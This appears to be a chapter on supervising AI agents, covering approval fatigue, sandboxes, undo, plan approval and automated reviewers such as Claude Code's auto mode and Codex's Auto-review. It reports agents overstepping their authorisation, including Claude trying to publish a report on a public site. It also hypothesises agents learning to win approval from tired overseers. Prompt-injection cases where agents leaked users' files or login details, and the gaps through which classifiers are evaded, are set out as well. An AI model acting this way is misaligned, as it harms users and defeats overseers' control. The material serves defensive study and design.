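One argument is that the user has to look for reasons to stop the agent while also wanting it to finish her task. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that it will do what its plan describes. When it rarely needs correcting, she becomes a passive observer and loses track of what it is doing. She also gets less practice at the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions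 when she has to take over.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to judge requests, and unlike fatigue, this loss doesn't go away with rest. The shop's overseer, for example, might repair failed jobs herself for years and then hand them to an agent. At first she can judge its requests from experience, but three years later she may have forgotten how the job works, or a new colleague may never have learned.

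Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired overseer approves whatever sounds confident, and developers count her approvals as successes, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, whether or not anyone intends it. Those summaries then make careful review even less likely.

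Decades of research on automation support the concern about passive monitoring. The evidence for lasting harm from AI is weaker, because it comes largely from other uses, such as writing essays, and from developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is a hypothesis about training, which developers could test by checking whether agents' explanations become more confident as their overseers tire.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and needs the person to authorise each step. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that explanations can help, but note that people seldom study them closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one. The third is that well-aligned agents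 won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven, and add that agents trained on the approvals of tired people may learn to get actions approved whether or not the actions deserve it.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | An example for the shop |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records whether she thinks the earlier run has crashed before she sees the agent's view |
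| Choice of decisions | The agent groups related changes, so that she reviews them together |
| Monitoring of reviews | The software checks whether she spends less time on each request while approving just as many |
| Training | She repairs a failed job by hand every few weeks |
| Scheduling | Two people take turns, with compulsory breaks |
| Roles | The reviewer knows the system and doesn't benefit from a quick approval |

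Research on security warnings suggests that friction works better when it directs the reviewer to the fact that matters, such as whether the earlier run is still active. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people click through the same dialog many times, then put critical information in a field that had been irrelevant until then. People were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when the design drew attention to the field and blocked the risky choice for a few seconds, or until they did something such as retype the text. An extra click may not be enough, since Akhawe and Felt found that people dismissed Chrome's warnings about malicious sites, which took two clicks, more often than Firefox's, which took one.

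Pausing on every request would slow reviews, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. An overseer could therefore reserve pauses for requests that might do permanent damage.

An employer can test whether reviews work by planting harmless requests that look dangerous, which security engineers call canaries. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea. One canary each working day gives about 20 a month. An overseer who catches 80% of them would refuse about 16, and one who catches 17% would refuse three or four. Twenty canaries are too few to reliably distinguish a 17% catch rate from a 5% one. Canaries might also improve reviews by making apparent threats more common, as they are in the approval game. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure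 instead of reviewing well.

Changing the reviewer's role may be the hardest remedy for a small organisation. The shop's overseer wants the sales report ready by morning, which gives her a reason to approve the deletion quickly. A colleague with no stake in the report might review the request more carefully, but only if he understood the job and his manager didn't judge him by how many requests he cleared.

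## Ways to ask less often

A strict whitelist spares the overseer from approval requests, but it also blocks unlisted actions she would have approved. Designers have four other ways to reduce requests. They can confine the agent to a space where it can do little harm, have it ask only about irreversible actions, have it ask once about a whole plan, or have a second model answer its requests. Each method lets a different set of unlisted actions run without the overseer's approval.

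### Confining the agent

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach and leaves it free to act within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system applies these limits to every program a command starts, so the agent can't get around them with a script. Both limits are necessary. Without the server limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's login keys to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system until it had network access. The user gets a permission request only when the agent tries to go outside these limits.

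Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% as a result. By the earlier formula for the oversight load, a person could then supervise about six agents in the time one used to take, if the remaining requests took no longer to review. They probably do take longer, because the routine steps stay inside the boundary and no longer need approval.

Confinement relies on the useful work happening inside the boundary and the harm outside it. This is roughly true when an agent writes a program or a proof. The shop's lock file is a mixed case. If it is in the agent's working folder, the agent can delete it even though nobody had thought of locks. But the job writes to a sales table on another machine, so the overseer has to let it reach that table through the boundary, and if the earlier run is still writing, some sales may be counted twice. In the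 payment outage, the whole repair involves changing machines outside any sandbox, so the agent would have to ask about all of the changes.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Stronger isolation causes other problems. The company first ran the whole Claude Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so the engineers moved the agent out and left only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

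A sandbox doesn't prevent harm done through the access it grants. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak the data it can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can damage the project. Claude Cowork, for example, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its list of approved destinations. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants every function reachable through it. A sandbox's boundary is thus a whitelist of places, and an entry on it can permit more than intended, just as a whitelist entry for "run Python programs" can.

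### Running what somebody can undo

If a mistake is easy to reverse, the overseer may not need to approve the action beforehand. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that software save a copy of a file, setting or database before the agent overwrites or deletes it, and that a person approve irreversible actions on outside systems, such as sending an email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an undo button for each reversible action. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a score for how reversible it is.

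The most detailed test comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who sort tools into five classes. At one end are tools that only read, and at the other are tools whose effects nobody can take back. Their software asks for approval unless an action changes nothing or the user can restore the earlier state exactly. Exact restoration has three conditions:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
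- The user can put it back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the agent's mistake doubles some of the shop's sales figures, and the overseer restores the table from a backup at noon. If a manager has already ordered stock based on the morning report, and the supplier has shipped it, restoring the table doesn't undo the order. Similarly, in the payment outage, the agent can reverse the change of route within a minute, but nobody can recall card numbers that have already leaked.

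Somebody therefore has to decide which actions count as reversible, and people disagree. A tool's developers can label it as read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with draft ratings they had written with AI help, and the two led to different classes for 118 of 481 tools. Using the developers' labels instead of the draft ratings would have removed an approval requirement for 20 tools and added one for 41.

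The draft ratings are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and reached a decision on 148. Of those decisions, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where somebody uses the tool, so a fixed label that is right for one company can be wrong for another.

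The rule also didn't reduce approval requests in the tests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that requires approval for every action that changes something. Of the 203 tools in their collection that do more than read, they rated only 31 as exactly reversible. The rule did catch more attacks. In the 29 runs where they could identify the attacker's action, it would have required approval for that action every time, compared with 18 times for the simpler rule. But all 11 extra catches came from treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read private data.

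Coding agents should benefit more, because much of their work changes files under version control. Claude Code's auto mode therefore lets the agent edit most project files without review.

Undoing an action can itself do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved version of a file erased the edits a colleague had made since. A method that merged the two versions kept edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping ones for a person to settle. Undoing the creation of a database table by deleting the table also deleted a row that somebody else had added. Undo therefore works best soon after a mistake, so somebody has to notice the mistake quickly.

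### Approving a plan

The overseer can approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore, then proposes changes without making them. Exploring first suits unfamiliar failures. In the sales job, the agent reads the log before writing its plan, so it can name the lock file that the overseer had never heard of. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests going further with a dry run, in which the agent simulates the plan and shows the changes it expects.

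Plan approval assumes that the agent can foresee what it will do. Wang and colleagues argue that it often can't, because new sub-goals emerge during the work and outside conditions change. They conclude that no fixed authorisation given at the start can be a complete solution.

Suppose an agent plans to move the nightly sales job to a new server. It will copy the job, point the managers' reports at the new server, email the managers the new address, and delete the old copy. After sending the email, it finds that the new server can't receive data from one of the shop's tills. It has to change the plan, and the overseer's choices depend on what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent has learned and what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back what the agent has learned by cutting text from its context, but it can roll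 back only some of the changes. Here the agent can point the reports back at the old server but can't unsend the email. A better plan would have left the email and the deletion until the new job had run successfully for a few nights.

If the software checks each action against the approved plan, the plan is in effect a whitelist for one task, and the agent has to stop and ask before departing from it. Claude Code is looser. Approving a plan switches the session to another permission mode, whose rules then determine which actions run. If the user chose to approve edits manually, the agent asks about each one. If she chose auto mode, a model reviews the new steps, and she may not learn that the plan has changed until the work is finished.

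Plan approval saves the most time on long, predictable tasks. If 5% of actions are unlisted, a 40-action task produces two requests on average. A plan with one revision also needs two approvals, and each probably takes longer than approving a single command. A 200-action task produces ten requests on average, so a plan that needs one or two revisions avoids most of the interruptions.

### A model in place of the person

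Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, as an automated reviewer. With a few exceptions, each action goes through these steps:

1. The software applies the user's own rules for what to deny, ask about or allow, after setting aside the broadest allow rules.
2. It lets read-only actions and most edits in the working folder run.
3. The classifier judges everything else, which is mainly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the folder.
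4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls because they might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans those results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

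By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running downloaded code, sending sensitive data externally, releasing software to customers, and changing shared infrastructure. The user can clear many of these blocks, but she has to name the action. For example, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

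After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval requests again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues without it.

In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to save a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. A whitelist without an entry for that site would also have stopped the leak, unless a broader entry let the agent reach the site.

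The classifier would have trouble judging whether the lock file is safe to delete, because the evidence that the earlier run has crashed is in the log, and the classifier doesn't see what the agent read there. One of its default rules blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so it may refuse the deletion even if it is safe, and the agent would then have to ask the overseer, who is asleep.

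OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. It keeps the agent in a sandbox and has a second agent answer the requests that would otherwise go to a person, most of which concern the sandbox's boundary (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the second agent judged them instead and denied seven. The first agent found a safer alternative to four of those and stopped to ask the user about three.

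| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from tool results | Removed before review | Included, and the reviewer can make read-only checks |
| When repeated blocks end automatic review | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Overeager actions missed in the company's own test | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The two miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show which product is better. The difference in evidence matters more for novel actions. Codex's reviewer could read the shop's log and check whether the earlier run was still active, but an attacker who could write to the log might influence the reviewer.

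### What the tests found

In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, regardless of session length. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through, so combining the two would have stopped 89.6%, though careful reviewers might catch more.

Auto mode did worse on the table's 52 real overeager actions, which came from Anthropic's own staff. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the same test of an earlier version of the classifier, a quick first judgement missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Having the model reason about each flagged action cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

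If each of 200 harmless actions in a task had an independent 0.4% chance of being needlessly blocked, only 45% of such tasks would finish without a needless block. A blocked agent can usually find another approach, though, so most of these blocks delay the task rather than make it fail.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making the changes. Among the attacks it had not seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

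Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test prompt injection, found that no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no reviewer at all. The test is more informative about Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a drop of about two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards, which might perform differently.

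Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to check them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model found such harm in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

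Neither comparison was randomised, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The systems may also have flagged sessions in the two modes at different rates. Teams that adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, or had more work that an agent could do unattended.

If auto mode caused the whole 25% increase in pull requests, those users had been shipping a fifth less under manual approval than they could have. That would be one of the few estimates from real work of how much usefulness is lost by asking a person. But it measures the number of pull requests rather than their value. Somebody also still has to review them, so some of the oversight work may have moved from the agent's actions to its finished work.

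### Objections to automated reviewers

Unlike a fixed rule, a model may not give the same answer every time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature". He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. OpenAI accepts the tradeoff in Auto-review, which Trębacz and colleagues write "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". They don't expect such systems to provide guarantees.

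When auto mode became the default in August 2026, Willison agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a circular dependency, in which an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way. If two reviewers each missed 11% of dangerous actions independently, both would miss only about 1.2%. If they made identical mistakes, both would still miss 11%. Removing tool results from the classifier's input stops attackers from manipulating it through those results, but an attack can still arrive in the user's own messages. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste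 in a prompt that looked like routine work but instructed Claude to send out login details. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks actions against the user's instructions would not flag this, because the instructions came from the user. Only limits on files and network access would have stopped it.

*Ajar* (2026) found the same weakness through external testing. In its tests, the instruction to make a particular call was normally in the agent's system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. When the instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

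Wang and colleagues add that some decisions depend on facts nobody has written down, such as which database the company considers untouchable. Anthropic's own analysis supports this. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) states a partial remedy in its title, but users must spell out what they permit, as they must with a whitelist.

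The most relevant objection for novel actions is that an automated reviewer permits whatever it doesn't recognise as harmful. Auto mode's block rules amount to a blacklist interpreted by a model. Unlike a text-matching rule, the model can recognise a forbidden effect in an unfamiliar form. For example, if the agent writes and runs a harmful program, the model judges what the program does. But a harm that the rules don't cover and the model doesn't recognise gets through. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. The tool that fetches them steals data, but the command gives no sign of this.

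Anthropic keeps extending the default rules. Later versions block links that carry private content in the URL and requests for a cloud machine's own credentials, two kinds of action that the earlier rules didn't name.

Auto mode refuses by default in some respects. It treats every destination as external unless the user has listed it as trusted, and it denies an action if the reviewer returns no verdict. Listing trusted servers and storage requires some of the configuration that makes sandboxes laborious, although users write the descriptions in ordinary prose. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends fixed deny rules, which the classifier can't override. A limit that the user states only in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", can disappear when the software shortens a long session.

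These methods can be combined. In Codex, the reviewer checks actions that would leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments. An attack then has to get past both the reviewer's judgement and a fixed boundary.

### Predicting what the user would say

Auto mode applies much the same standards to everyone, but users differ in what they would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual decisions. They asked 205 people whether they would let an assistant share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. A language model then predicted each person's other answers from their earlier answers, some facts about the person, and the choices of people with similar preferences.

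The model's predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time for the quarter of requests where it was most confident. If software answered only those requests, the user would still have to answer the other three-quarters. When the model answered every request, it granted 15.2% of the ones that users had refused.

The model's accuracy fell to 66.9% when it had no record of a person's decisions. Users had allowed 69% of the requests in the data, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have been slightly more accurate, but it would also have allowed every request they refused. Giving the model a person's answers to one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

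The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Wu and colleagues counted only the answers "always share" and "never share". They left out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are the ones where a user thinks her answer may depend on the circumstances.

A correct prediction can also reproduce a user's mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and an accurate model of those people would share it too.

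The study covers only data sharing, where similar requests recur and people's preferences are fairly stable. In the payment outage, the overseer's answer depends on whether the warehouse connection is secure, which the records of her earlier approvals don't show.
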